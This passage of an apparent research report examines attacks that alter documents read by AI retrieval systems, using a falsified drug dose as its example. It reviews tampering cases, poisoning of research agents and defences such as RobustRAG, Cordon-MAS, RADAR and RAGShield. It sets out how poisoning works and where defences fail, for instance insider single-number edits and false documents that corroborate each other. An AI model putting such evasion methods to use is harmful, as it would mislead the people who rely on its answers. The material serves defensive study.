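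One of the paper's results also shows that tuning can matter. In a larger mixed test, raising the threshold for Llama from 0.50 to 0.71 increased recall from 40.8% to 57.5% but reduced precision from 96.1% to 71.9%. The 40% recall on mixed attacks is therefore not a fixed limit, although the additional detections may not have included any swaps.

Their conclusion is convincing when a document's decisive fact appears nowhere else. The likelihood-ratio argument leads to the same prediction, because the signals have no evidence to combine. But the same architecture caught some swaps among the programming rules, where other documents could conflict with the altered one. The limit on detection depends at least as much on the collection's contents as on the detector's design.

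Tuning the detector for one system may not work for another either. With Qwen 3.5 35B, which tends to hedge its answers, the documents appeared to support the answers less well, and the detector flagged 21 to 23 of the 85 clean samples. On the FEVER claims, accuracy was 73%, again below the 85% from approving everything. The checks added about 15 seconds per question on an ordinary processor.

### Asking a language model to find the error

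A language model may know the original fact, so it could recognise a false one that leaves no trace in the text. Qiu and colleagues tested this with HaluText, a collection based largely on Wikipedia passages and question-answering datasets. Language models had altered names, numbers and other details to an obvious, moderate or subtle degree. Fourteen models then judged whether each passage contained an error, and an answer of "uncertain" earned half a point. These are some of the results in English:

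| Model | Accuracy | Locating the errors (F1) | Located errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 73.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 60.1% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 47.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 42.9% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 25.4% | 15.0% |

The best model did far better on such passages than any detector that relies on surface signs could be expected to. But most models were much better at recognizing that something was wrong than at finding what it was.

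Average recall across the models was 87.5% for obvious changes, 76.7% for moderate ones and 81.6% for subtle ones. Subtle changes may have been easier to catch than moderate ones because a passage could contain many of them. One example, about the song "There! I've Said It Again", had five altered details and an invented reference to *Variety* magazine. If a model had an independent 25% chance of detecting each of six errors, it would flag the passage 82% of the time, compared with 25% for a passage with one such error, like the altered Tarvexil bulletin.

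The models also raised many false alarms, which recall does not measure. Across models and languages, accuracy averaged roughly 65% and recall about 82%. If half of the passages were genuine, the models scored only about 48% on those, with "uncertain" again counting as half. A hospital that screened its documents with a typical model from this group would have to investigate a large share of its genuine bulletins.

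Detection depended heavily on what the models knew. In Chinese, models that made fewer factual errors in their own writing were better at locating errors in the passages (correlation 0.83). Web search improved the results of five Qwen3 models, generally by more than extended reasoning did. Wikipedia facts also make the test easier, since the models had probably seen many of the originals in training. When Qiu and colleagues supplied English descriptions of invented people, places and other things, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" 93.2% of the time. That is sensible for an unfamiliar subject, but a model that knew nothing about Tarvexil would presumably be just as uncertain about the genuine bulletin.

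Models can also correct errors they haven't been told about. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in answers to difficult questions, many about software, mathematics or logic. They swapped entities, reversed causes and effects, inverted logical conditions or removed crucial details. When asked only to improve the answers, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors and Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7%.

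These rates are hard to compare with those on HaluText. Every answer contained an error, so the test did not measure how often the models would damage a correct one. A model could also work out some errors from context. In one example, a database command for deleting inactive accounts had lost its condition and would have deleted every account.

Errors that a model cannot fix unaided are also harder for it to judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed Gemini 3 Flash pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B, only one of which had corrected the planted error. Gemini preferred the corrected version in 87.7% of pairs when it had fixed the same error unaided, but in 72.2% when it had needed a hint. A model's checks of its own work are therefore least reliable for the errors it missed the first time.

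## Cases from the field and studies of human readers

Outside the laboratory, people have usually exposed altered documents by comparing them with an unaltered copy. The best-documented case targeted human readers and dates from 2016, before AI systems routinely read documents for people.

### A stolen report with ten extra articles

In October 2016 the journalist David Satter, a critic of the Russian government, typed his password into a fake Google page. About two weeks later CyberBerkut, a group that presents itself as pro-Russian hacktivists, published some of his files. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab compared those files with originals from Satter in *Tainted Leaks* (2017).

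Several of the documents showed no sign of tampering, but Satter's report to the National Endowment for Democracy, a US grantmaker, differed greatly from the original. The report covered an investigative reporting project at Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the US government. The original listed 14 articles, all from Radio Liberty, while CyberBerkut's version listed 24. Someone had removed the broadcaster's name, changed dates and totals to fit the longer list, and deleted a note about a translator that would have contradicted the longer list. Most of the ten added articles concerned corruption among people close to Vladimir Putin, and opposition politician Alexei Navalny's work appeared repeatedly. The report now seemed to show that Americans were paying for Navalny's investigations.

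Almost all of the added articles were real, so a reader who looked them up would have found them. Only their connection with the project was false. Adding ten entries goes further than changing a decisive fact, so the document falls between alteration and fabrication, but the genuine report around the entries made them credible. Russia's state news agency, RIA Novosti, cited the document as evidence of "over 20" reports meant to discredit the president, although the original listed only 14. Other outlets repeated the story, which made one altered document look like several sources.

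This comparison relies on Satter's own copy. The evidence is stronger in a second case, because both versions were leaked. In November 2015 CyberBerkut published papers stolen from the Open Society Foundations, a US-based grantmaker. Navalny's anti-corruption foundation had been added to a budget and two other documents. Another site, DC Leaks, later released the same papers without the additions. The magazine *Foreign Policy* noticed the differences, and Citizen Lab confirmed them against originals from the foundations' staff.

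The editing had left small mistakes. In the budget, a dollar amount appeared in the column for the approval date, and in a strategy paper "an" remained before "news sites". These mistakes might make a careful reader suspicious, but they also occur in genuine office documents, and they don't reveal the original text.

Navalny could deny receiving the money, but he had never held the original documents, so he couldn't prove that someone had changed them. Only the victims of the theft could do that, and Citizen Lab points out that such victims may be unwilling or forbidden to publish the genuine versions.

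### Casualty figures with the digits switched

An altered US military document from 2023 is much closer to the Tarvexil bulletin. The classified papers that leaked that spring included a map with estimates of losses in the war in Ukraine. Snopes (2023) describes two versions, one on the message board 4chan and one on Russian-language Telegram channels. Check Your Fact's *Did The Leaked Pentagon Documents Show Ukraine Suffered 71,000 Dead?* (2023) quotes a tweet that lists further differences.

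| Estimate | 4chan version | Telegram version |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian troops killed | 16,000–17,500 | 61,000–71,500 |
| Russian troops killed | up to 43,500 | up to 17,500 |
| Russian vehicles lost | 6,004 | 600 |

The editor had only switched digits in the Ukrainian death figures, turning 16 into 61 and 17.5 into 71.5. The Grayzone, an American outlet, reported 71,500 Ukrainian dead and a ratio of about four Ukrainian deaths to one Russian. The upper estimates in the 4chan version give about 2.5 Russian deaths for every Ukrainian one.

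The investigative group Bellingcat traced the documents back through several online communities. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Leaked US documents on Ukraine could have been posted in winter* (2023), a user of the chat service Discord had posted the map with the lower Ukrainian figures on 4 March, a month before it appeared on 4chan and Telegram. The Telegram image had visible traces of editing, and Snopes calls it crudely doctored. Those traces might not help an AI system that reads documents as plain text, because transcribing the image keeps the number "71.5k" but loses the signs that it was edited.

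In a third case, outsiders never learned what had changed. Hackers broke into the European Union's medicines regulator, EMA, in late 2020 and stole files on the BioNTech-Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, as DW's *Hackers 'manipulated' stolen COVID vaccine papers* (2021) reports. They then leaked some of the files. EMA announced that the hackers had manipulated part of the correspondence "in a way which could undermine trust in vaccines". It did not say what they had changed, according to MyJoyOnline. EMA could check the leak against its own records, but everyone else knew only that some of the messages were unreliable, so the warning cast doubt on the genuine ones too.

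In all these cases, an unaltered copy existed and someone had a strong reason to look for it. Leaked secrets attract that kind of attention, but a routine dosage bulletin does not. The known cases prove that people use the method, but they don't show how common it is, because nobody records alterations that go unnoticed. The detected edits may also be clumsier than average, since clumsy edits are easier to find.

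### Cloned news sites

The Russian campaign Doppelganger, which researchers exposed in 2022, borrowed the credibility of newspapers such as *Bild* and *The Guardian*. Its operators copied the newspapers' designs, put the copies at similar web addresses and filled them with invented articles. In this report's terms, these are fabricated passages under a false letterhead.

A reader can expose a cloned site without examining the story, by checking the site's address or whether the real newspaper has a record of the article. Neither check would expose an in-place edit to the Tarvexil bulletin. But a cloned article has no original to compare it with, so showing that its content is false requires investigating the events it describes.

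### False facts in Wikipedia

Researchers can use Wikipedia to measure how quickly people correct false facts in a source that many readers trust. Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) describes an early attempt by the professor Alexander Halavais. He inserted obscure errors, such as a claim that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years. He expected the errors to last for some time, but volunteers removed every one within three hours and rebuked him.

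The philosopher P.D. Magnus added invented details to Wikipedia articles about philosophers for *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (Magnus, 2008), and tried to keep his edits from being linked to one another. His raw data, published as *Fibs in Wikipedia*, cover 36 false sentences from late 2007. Editors removed 15 and flagged three within 48 hours, leaving the other 18 in place.

Editors dealt with 14 of the sentences in the first six hours, but only four of the remaining 22 in the next 42 hours. Twice, an editor who removed one false sentence also removed the next two in the series. Anderson (2008), in *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, reports that editors on "vandal patrol", who check a suspicious user's other changes, fixed 20–25% of the falsehoods. An attacker who changes only one dose would leave no other changes to check. Corrections took about twice as long on less prominent articles.

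Wikipedia had changed a great deal by the time Magnus repeated the study for *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023), but the results were surprisingly similar. In an experiment that continued past the first two days, Gregory Kohs inserted misinformation into 30 articles, and in 63% of cases it lasted for weeks or months, as Durusau (2015) reports in *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist*. Each experiment used so few articles that the choice of pages could account for much of the difference between Kohs's result and Halavais's.

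All of the sentences in Magnus's data were additions, including one that said a wild dog mauled Kierkegaard as a child. An editor can challenge such a sentence because it has no source, which is how Magnus's three flagged sentences drew attention. If someone instead changes a number in a footnoted sentence, the footnote remains, and an editor would have to open the source to find the discrepancy. In an opinion piece on falsified content, The Signpost (2013), Wikipedia's community newspaper, ranks falsehoods by their potential to fool editors and separates those under a legitimate reference from those with none. It also warns that false information can go unnoticed on pages that no experienced editor watches. Altered facts may therefore last longer than Magnus's inventions, although neither Magnus's experiment nor its repetition tested this directly.

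Errors can last far longer than any of these experiments. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026) covers research on 1,181 Wikipedia citations to retracted scientific papers. Editors had added just over half of them before the retraction, when the paper still seemed sound. Some corrections were quick, but the median time was 3.68 years. These citations are outdated sources, not attacks, but the delay suggests that people are slow to recheck a statement that looked acceptable when it was new. An altered number that survives the first few hours may go uncorrected for the same reason.

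Ethics limits what such experiments can measure, because real readers see the false sentences. Magnus inserted only minor false details about philosophers' lives, such as a claim that Spinoza sold stolen jewellery. A researcher could not responsibly put a false drug dose on a public page to see how long it stayed there. Editors might catch a false dose sooner, since medical pages probably get closer scrutiny, but the experiments on philosophers cannot show whether they would.

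They also count only corrections, which leaves out readers who spotted an error but didn't correct it. Other readers may not notice the error at all. Psychologists have studied this with questions that contain a wrong name. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. The wrong name fits the subject well enough that people overlook it, much as 60 mg fits a dosage bulletin. A nurse reading about Tarvexil would be even less likely to notice the wrong dose, because most people have no dose limit in memory to compare with the text.

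### Research agents and pages that anyone can edit

Deep-research agents are AI systems that split a question into many web searches and write a report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a subscription or choosing antivirus software. Between 17% and 23% of the pages that the agents retrieved came from platforms where anyone can contribute, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and the same pages kept reappearing for different questions on a topic.

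The researchers then simulated an attacker adding text to the most frequently retrieved of these pages. A program intercepted the search results and added about 13 words recommending an invented product, service or business to the short extract from that page, leaving the live sites unchanged. GPT-4o mini wrote the reports.

| Agent | Runs that retrieved the planted text | Reports that named the invention | Share of those runs in which the report named it |
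|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

When the planted text reached the agent, an invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, and an invented cryptocurrency appeared in 0% to 30%. Each percentage is based on only a handful of questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model was less likely to accept an unknown currency.

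After the researchers released a draft, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements reported that people were already trying such attacks there. The moderators changed their practices, and the researchers responded with a further simulation on 460 questions about supplements. The agent recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

In *The RAG Paradox*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) invented a person called Vyrelin Drosamir and published a profile on LinkedIn and Wikipedia. Both ChatGPT and Perplexity used the profile in their answers, which shows that text from an outsider can reach commercial systems. However, the test was easy because no genuine document about Drosamir existed to contradict the profile. Zhang and colleagues did not attack the commercial agents they studied because they considered it unethical to publish false content on the live web.

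Both studies added new text rather than changing existing facts, so their results do not carry over directly to altered documents. On Reddit, which supplied more than half of the user-written pages for each agent, a stranger can reply to a comment but cannot rewrite it. Wikipedia is the main platform in the study where strangers can change each other's words. Calculated from the published results, Wikipedia and four smaller sources together made up at most 1.6% of all the pages any agent retrieved. The researchers chose topics on which people seek community advice, so questions about history or science might lead agents to Wikipedia far more often.

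If an attacker can edit a frequently retrieved page, changing existing text might be more effective than adding new text. The planted recommendations had to compete with genuine ones, and the agent left about half or more of them out of its report even after retrieving them. A changed founding date or population figure would not face that competition on the page, because it would replace the correct one.

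### Why a misled AI system would be hard to recognise

None of these cases shows that an altered document misled an AI system in everyday use. The best-known mistakes of this kind were obvious. Zhang and colleagues recall that Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, repeating an 11-year-old joke from Reddit. Nobody had altered the joke, and readers noticed the advice because it was absurd. If an assistant gave a wrong but plausible answer, such as 60 mg as the limit for Tarvexil, readers would probably see no reason to report it.

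Suppose a patient faints after taking the higher dose. Fainting is a known side effect, so the hospital may not suspect the assistant. If it does, an investigator will open the bulletin. If the bulletin still contains 60 mg, the assistant appears to have quoted the regulator correctly. If someone has since restored the true figure, or if the attacker changed the text only on its way to the model, the investigator will find 40 mg and probably conclude that the model made up the answer. To tell an attack from a hallucination, the hospital would need a record of the exact text the model read and a reliable copy of the original.

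Even with both versions, the investigator could not rule out a typing error. Establishing who made the change can be even harder. Citizen Lab had Satter's original report, the messages that tricked him and a list of 218 targets of the same phishing operation. It found strong circumstantial evidence of Russian government sponsorship but no conclusive proof, and it could not establish how the report got from Satter's inbox to CyberBerkut's website. CyberBerkut had published the report as screenshots, which removed the metadata that might have recorded when someone edited the file.

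## Trials of defences that weigh sources or check document history

In real cases, investigators exposed the altered documents by finding a second copy. Some defences automate this by comparing sources with each other, and others compare a document with a record of its approved text. Researchers have tested most of these defences on fabricated passages and injected instructions, and only two of the trials below included altered documents.

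### One answer per document

When a language model reads ten passages together, one false passage can affect how it uses the other nine. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer the question from one passage at a time. A program then combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a vote. For open questions, it extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer and discards the rare ones. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

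This design allows a mathematical guarantee. If an attacker controls k′ of the retrieved passages and the leading answer is more than k′ votes ahead among the remaining genuine passages, that answer wins whatever the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. In-place edits are somewhat harder to withstand than added passages, because the attacker can choose a passage that supports the right answer and change its vote. An added passage can only displace the lowest-ranked passage from the search results.

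With one malicious passage in ten, the guarantee covered 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, but 26% to 38% of open questions with short answers. These figures come from tests of two small models released in 2023. Actual attacks did less damage than the worst case, and neither PoisonedRAG nor injected instructions succeeded in more than 15% of trials. When five of the ten passages were malicious, the guarantee covered no questions. Xiang and colleagues point out that if malicious passages outnumber useful ones, even a person could not find the answer from the passages alone.

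"Useful" is an important condition. In the Tarvexil example, the nurse's question may retrieve ten passages of which only the bulletin gives a dose. The model would then answer "I don't know" nine times and "60 mg" once. In the settings for short answers, a keyword survives if its count reaches

μ = min(0.2 × n, 3),

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". Here n is 1, so μ is 0.2 and "60 mg" goes through unopposed. If five passages gave a dose and only one was false, μ would be 1, and both "40 mg" and "60 mg" would reach the final step. The program would discard a value with a single supporter only if at least six passages gave a dose.

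The threshold also affects how many questions the system answers correctly. *TRIS* reports a test of a simplified RobustRAG on 30 questions from Natural Questions under the PoisonedRAG attack. Depending on the threshold, the attack succeeded in 6.7% to 16.7% of trials, and the system answered 23.3% to 36.7% of the questions correctly. With 50 retrieved documents, it needed 31 to 36 model calls per question. Isolating documents from one another may reduce accuracy more when the answer requires facts from several of them, as in HotpotQA. But the same setting gave 5% correct answers on HotpotQA in one test and 53% in a smaller one, and the paper leaves the discrepancy unexplained.

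### Reputations and a graph of documents

RobustRAG gives every passage the same weight, whoever supplied it. SecureCollaRAG, the defence that Wang and colleagues proposed in the ATA paper, also keeps a reputation for each source. It works in four steps:

1. Each source returns its five best documents for the question. A server links documents that are similar in content and category, which produces a graph.
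2. A graph neural network, a model that judges each item partly by the items linked to it, gives every document a credibility score between 0 and 1. It considers the source's reputation and 12 features of the document, including length, keywords, emotional tone and number of links.
3. A language model checks documents with middling scores for violations of common sense, and the network scores them again.
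4. The system discards documents with low scores, passes on the rest and updates the reputations.

The update is a moving average:

new reputation = β × old reputation + (1 − β) × average credibility of the source's current documents

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly a reputation changes.

Changing 40 mg to 60 mg in the Tarvexil bulletin would leave its length, tone, category and almost all of its links unchanged. If SecureCollaRAG detected the edit, it would probably do so through the source's record on other documents or the common-sense check.

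Wang and colleagues compared SecureCollaRAG with RobustRAG and FilterRAG. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues designed FilterRAG specifically to counter PoisonedRAG (*Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2025). FilterRAG has a small model draft an answer from each document. It then counts how often words related to the question or the draft occur in the document and divides that count by the number of different words. PoisonedRAG's passages tend to score high because they contain many of these related words. The altered bulletin would score the same as the genuine one, because "60" replaces "40" in both the document and the draft answer.

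Fewer than half of the sources in the comparison were malicious. The table's first two columns give attack success rates with DeepSeek-V3, and the last two are averages over four collections and three models, calculated from the published results.

| Defence | ATA, medical notes | ATA, Natural Questions | ATA, average | PoisonedRAG, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 65.0% | 58.5% | 69.7% |
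| RobustRAG | 38.4% | 51.5% | 42.6% | 60.2% |
| FilterRAG | 18.2% | 42.4% | 30.5% | 17.7% |
| SecureCollaRAG | 5.7% | 27.1% | 19.3% | 15.5% |

SecureCollaRAG had the lowest average success rate for both attacks, but its best result against ATA was 5.7%, on medical notes. On the same notes, ATA succeeded in 25.8% of trials with Qwen-2.5-14B and 18.6% with LLaMA3-8B. These rates count every wrong answer, including ordinary mistakes. On Natural Questions, a much cruder attack left 10.5% of answers wrong under SecureCollaRAG, so ordinary mistakes probably explain less than half of the 27.1%.

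FilterRAG stopped PoisonedRAG much more often than it stopped ATA, as expected from its design. It still cut ATA's average success rate by almost half, which is surprising because the filter should not detect a change to one number. A possible explanation is that the language model that writes ATA's edits changed more wording than it needed to alter the decisive facts.

RobustRAG did worse on the medical notes than no defence, probably in part because Wang and colleagues applied it separately to the documents from each source. A malicious source controls all of its own documents, so they can all vote for the false answer, and RobustRAG's guarantee does not cover that situation. Pooling the documents from all sources before the vote might have given a better result. SecureCollaRAG also had the advantage of being tested on the same kind of alteration it was trained on. Wang and colleagues used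 ATA to poison the four collections, then trained their network on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. It could do worse against unfamiliar kinds of alteration.

Altered documents were much harder to recognise, as the sources' reputations show. On the medical notes, malicious sources ended with an average reputation of 0.018 under PoisonedRAG and 0.287 under ATA, while the reputation of genuine sources fell from 0.885 to 0.818. The gap is still wide enough to tell the two groups apart, at least when a malicious source alters many documents. A source that altered one document in 100 would keep a reputation of about 0.81 even if the network gave the altered document a score of zero, and that reputation would make the false dose more credible.

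### A risk bound that assumes separable documents

Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem. They define the risk R as the probability that the system accepts a malicious document plus the probability that it rejects a genuine one, and they conclude that

R ≤ ε + (1 − ε) × e^(−γ).

Here γ is the margin by which the network separates malicious documents from genuine ones, and ε is the probability that a document falls short of that margin. The risk is at most 5.9% when γ = 3 and ε = 1%, but the limit rises to 60% when γ = 0.7 and ε = 20%, which would give a hospital little assurance. The theorem also requires a decision threshold between e^(−γ) and 1 − e^(−γ), which exists only if γ exceeds about 0.69.

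The bound assumes that malicious sources are a minority, that they act independently, and that the network can separate their documents from genuine ones. The third assumption is the most doubtful for altered documents. Wang and colleagues justify it with a plot in which PoisonedRAG's documents form a separate cluster. They add in their proof that training pulls each group together and pushes the two groups apart, but training can do this reliably only if the groups differ in something the network measures. The same paper's plot of ATA's documents shows them scattered, which undermines the assumption.

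Error rates are better evidence than a two-dimensional plot, which can hide differences that a trained network can use. In the test on medical notes with DeepSeek-V3, SecureCollaRAG accepted 6.4% of ATA's documents and 0.25% of PoisonedRAG's. Alteration therefore made the documents harder to tell from genuine ones, but the system still rejected most of them, partly because of its common-sense check.

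Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, report a related problem with explanations written by groups of AI agents. They measured the angle between each explanation's embedding and the centre of the honest group. A tenth of the honest explanations were more than 0.99 radians from the centre, while the attacks were typically between 0.58 and 0.85 radians away, so no cut-off could exclude most of the attacks without also excluding many honest explanations. When the agents had to use a stricter format, the honest explanations moved about 20 times closer together, while the attacks stayed as far away as before.

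Those attacks corrupted the reasoning but kept the verdict, so they differ from attacks that change a dose. But the finding suggests comparing specific values instead of whole passages. If the Tarvexil limit from each of five sources were entered in a form, one "60" among four "40"s would be obvious.

### Noticing a contradiction and acting on the false claim

A model may give a false answer even after identifying a contradiction between its documents. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, call this the monitoring-control gap. They told a model to look for contradictions between documents, ignore suspicious information and prefer "I don't know" when documents conflicted. This reduced the share of questions on which the model endorsed a planted false claim from 34% to 24%. They report that when the model still endorsed the false claim, its written reasoning had identified the contradictions.

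The model also replied "I don't know" to 82% of the poisoned questions. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so some answers probably did both. Fasolino's model similarly quoted an altered value and then did not commit to an answer.

Cordon-MAS, the defence that Yu and colleagues propose, keeps the documents away from the model that writes the final answer. An Extractor reads them and turns each statement into a short record, such as "Tarvexil; maximum daily dose over 65; 60 mg". An Auditor sees only these records and gives each claim a risk score:

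R = I × (1 − S)

I measures how much the answer would change without the claim, and S is the share of other documents' claims about the same subject that agree with it. The Auditor rejects a claim if R is above 0.65. Another component then checks whether enough evidence remains to answer the question.

Across five collections, attacks using fabricated passages succeeded on 2.1% of questions with Cordon-MAS, 14.3% with RobustRAG and 27.5% with no defence. However, Cordon-MAS answered only 60% of questions when the documents were clean. It was right on 78% to 86% of those, so it answered about 49% of all questions correctly, compared with about 53% for the undefended system. The undefended system answered the other 47% wrongly, whereas Cordon-MAS declined most of the questions it did not answer correctly.

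The Extractor removes persuasive wording, which helps against passages written to mislead, but the altered bulletin has no such wording. The Auditor would probably still stop the bulletin because its risk score would be far above 0.65. If no other document gives the dose, S is 0, and I is close to 1 because the whole answer depends on the claim. The genuine bulletin would get the same score, so the nurse would not receive the correct dose either.

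Attackers could lower the score by supplying a second document that agrees with the bulletin. When Yu and colleagues planted several false documents that supported each other, the false claims passed the Auditor 70.3% of the time and the whole system 63.3% of the time. They conclude that a defence against such attacks needs evidence from outside the collection, for example on where each document came from. The low success rate of ordinary attacks is also uncertain, because on one collection of scientific claims it was 2.0% with one sample of questions and 26.5% with another.

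### A memory of earlier answers

The true dose may change, so a defence that always trusts the older value will eventually be wrong. RADAR (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish attacks from real changes by storing its previous answer to each question.

RADAR first has a language model draft a short answer from every document, and an NLI model measures which answers support or contradict each other. It then builds a network in which every document has a link to "reliable" and a link to "unreliable". The "reliable" link is strong if the document ranks high in the search results and agrees with many others. The "unreliable" link is strong if well-supported documents contradict the document. RADAR also links documents that agree with each other. An algorithm then finds the set of links with the lowest total strength that can be cut so that each document stays connected to only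 one side, and RADAR answers from the documents on the reliable side.

The previous answer joins this network as if it were another document. RADAR updates its belief in that answer with a form of Bayes' theorem:

new belief = πL / [πL + (1 − π)(1 − L)]

where π is the earlier support for the answer and L is its average support among the new documents.

Suppose RADAR answered "40 mg" last week with π = 0.8, and today the altered bulletin is the only document that gives a dose. With L at 0.02, the belief in 40 mg falls to 7.5%, and RADAR would almost certainly report 60 mg instead. If four of five documents still gave 40 mg, L would be about 0.8 and the belief would rise to 94%, so RADAR would probably reject the bulletin. Both results would be the same if the regulator had really raised the limit. The memory makes the system more stable, but whether it accepts the new value still depends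 on how many other documents give it.

Chen and colleagues tested RADAR on 500 questions whose answers change over time, with 50 web pages retrieved at each step. When a fabricated passage ranked first in the search results, RADAR answered 63.6% of questions correctly, compared with 45.0% for RobustRAG and 25.7% for a system with no defence. The attack succeeded in 17.5% of cases against RADAR, 34.3% against RobustRAG and 53.2% against the undefended system. When there was no attack, RADAR was slightly more accurate than the undefended system (74.0% compared with 70.8%). RADAR needs to store only about a kilobyte per question because it keeps the previous answer instead of all the old documents.

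The trial used fabricated passages and injected instructions, but no altered documents. Its accuracy figures also combine all time steps, so they do not show how RADAR performs just after an answer has changed, when a genuine update is hardest to distinguish from an attack.

### Signed documents and edits from inside

Before installing a component, software companies often check who made it and whether anyone has changed it. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) applies the same idea to the documents that government AI systems read.

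A document needs a valid digital signature and a matching hash (a short code computed from the text) to enter the collection. It also receives a trust value, from 1.0 for laws and official registers down to 0.1 for unsigned material. The search step multiplies a document's similarity to the question by this value, and answers to medical or legal questions require a trust value of at least 0.8. Later stages show the model where each passage came from and keep a log.

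Signatures do not stop an employee who has a valid key, so RAGShield also compares the embeddings of new documents with those already in the collection. It makes three checks:

- **Contradiction:** the similarity to an authoritative document is between 0.55 and 0.92, so the two share a subject but are not identical.
- **Corroboration:** too few existing documents have a similarity of at least 0.75.
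- **Outlier:** the similarity to the average document on the subject is below 0.70.

The test collection contained 500 passages from Natural Questions. Patil added 63 malicious documents and asked 200 questions. In a separate test, an insider replaced 20 of the passages with copies that had a single number changed, for example from 1788 to 1789. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | Full RAGShield |
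|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider adds documents | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider forges signatures | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacker hides text in signed documents | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider adds signed documents | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Insider who knows the defence adds signed documents | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Insider changes one number in stored documents | – | – | 17.5% |

Patil describes the last result as a complete failure to detect in-place edits. Changing 4% of the passages led to wrong answers on about 35 of the 200 questions.

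Patil's explanation is that the content checks examine only new documents, but extending them to stored documents would probably not have helped. The edited passages had an average similarity of 0.9964 to the originals, and the contradiction check ignores anything above 0.92. The other two checks compare a passage with its neighbours, and such a small edit barely changes the passage's position. An insider could therefore add a near-identical altered copy of the Tarvexil bulletin as a new document without triggering the contradiction check. A genuine leaflet about the same drug, written in different words, would be more likely to have a similarity between 0.55 and 0.92 and raise an alarm.

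This is hard to reconcile with Patil's claim that the checks catch a tax deduction changed from $15,000 to $15,500. Perhaps the added documents in those tests differed from the originals in more than the number.

The zeros in the table also call for some caution. The test collection was tiny compared with the millions of documents a government system might hold. Patil simulated the signatures and the competing defences instead of running full versions. The attack success rate stayed at 0% at every outlier threshold Patil tried from 0.50 to 0.90, which suggests the added documents were easy to recognise.

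RAGShield also claims to prove that if a share p of the documents have valid signatures and the attacker cannot sign, the attack's success rate is at most (1 − p) times the rate without a defence. With 90% of documents signed, a success rate of 13% would fall to at most 1.3%. This would follow if damage were proportional to the unsigned share, but the PoisonedRAG attack needs only about five passages per question. If a system accepts any new unsigned documents, an attacker can aim all of them at the questions that matter. If it accepts none, an attacker who cannot sign has a success rate of zero, whatever p is.

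To counter in-place edits, Patil proposes hash pinning, regular comparison with authoritative sources, and a new signature for every change. Patil did not test these measures, but how they would work is well understood.

### What a hash or a signature proves

Changing one digit in a document barely changes its embedding, but any change to the text changes its hash. RAGShield uses SHA-256, a standard method that turns a text of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing 40 to 60 in the Tarvexil bulletin gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same hash. To *pin* the bulletin, the hospital stores the hash of the approved version where people who can edit the collection cannot reach it. The system later computes the bulletin's hash again and compares it with the stored one.

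The comparison is safest immediately before the model reads the text, because a check on entry misses later edits and a check on the stored file misses changes made in a cache on the way to the model. *TrustRAG* (2026) describes a system that does roughly this. It hashes the documents that the search returns, compares the hashes with records on a blockchain and stops if they do not match.

Most systems store documents as short passages, so each passage needs its own protection. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) describes a design in which one key is enough to add a passage, but changing an existing one requires signatures from several editors. A public log and version numbers prevent an attacker from bringing back an old release. However, the paper warns that a valid signature does not prove that a stored embedding belongs to its text. An attacker who could choose the embeddings could keep the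 current bulletin out of the search results without changing its text.

Hashes and signatures respond differently to the same events:

| What happened | Pinned hash | Regulator's signature |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider changes 40 to 60 in the stored bulletin | Alarm | Invalid |
| The regulator issues a genuine limit of 60 mg | Alarm until the hospital approves the new version | Valid |
| An employee of the regulator signs a false limit of 60 mg | Alarm until the hospital approves the new version | Valid |
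| Someone restores an old signed bulletin with an outdated limit | Alarm | Valid, unless the system also checks the version |
| The bulletin was wrong when the hospital first approved it | No alarm | Valid |

A matching hash proves only that the text is the one the hospital approved, and a valid signature proves only that someone with the regulator's key signed it. The dose could still be wrong, or the signer dishonest. *Beyond the Document* (2026) makes the same point about signed statements in general.

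Signatures also protect readers only if the system requires them. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) examines C2PA, an open standard that attaches a signed record of origin and edits to a file. Forging this record is practically impossible, but an attacker could easily delete it from a copy of the bulletin, change the dose and publish the result as an unsigned page. A hospital could refuse all unsigned documents, but this would currently exclude much useful material. Patil notes that most government documents have no signing system, although the US Government Publishing Office already signs the Federal Register.

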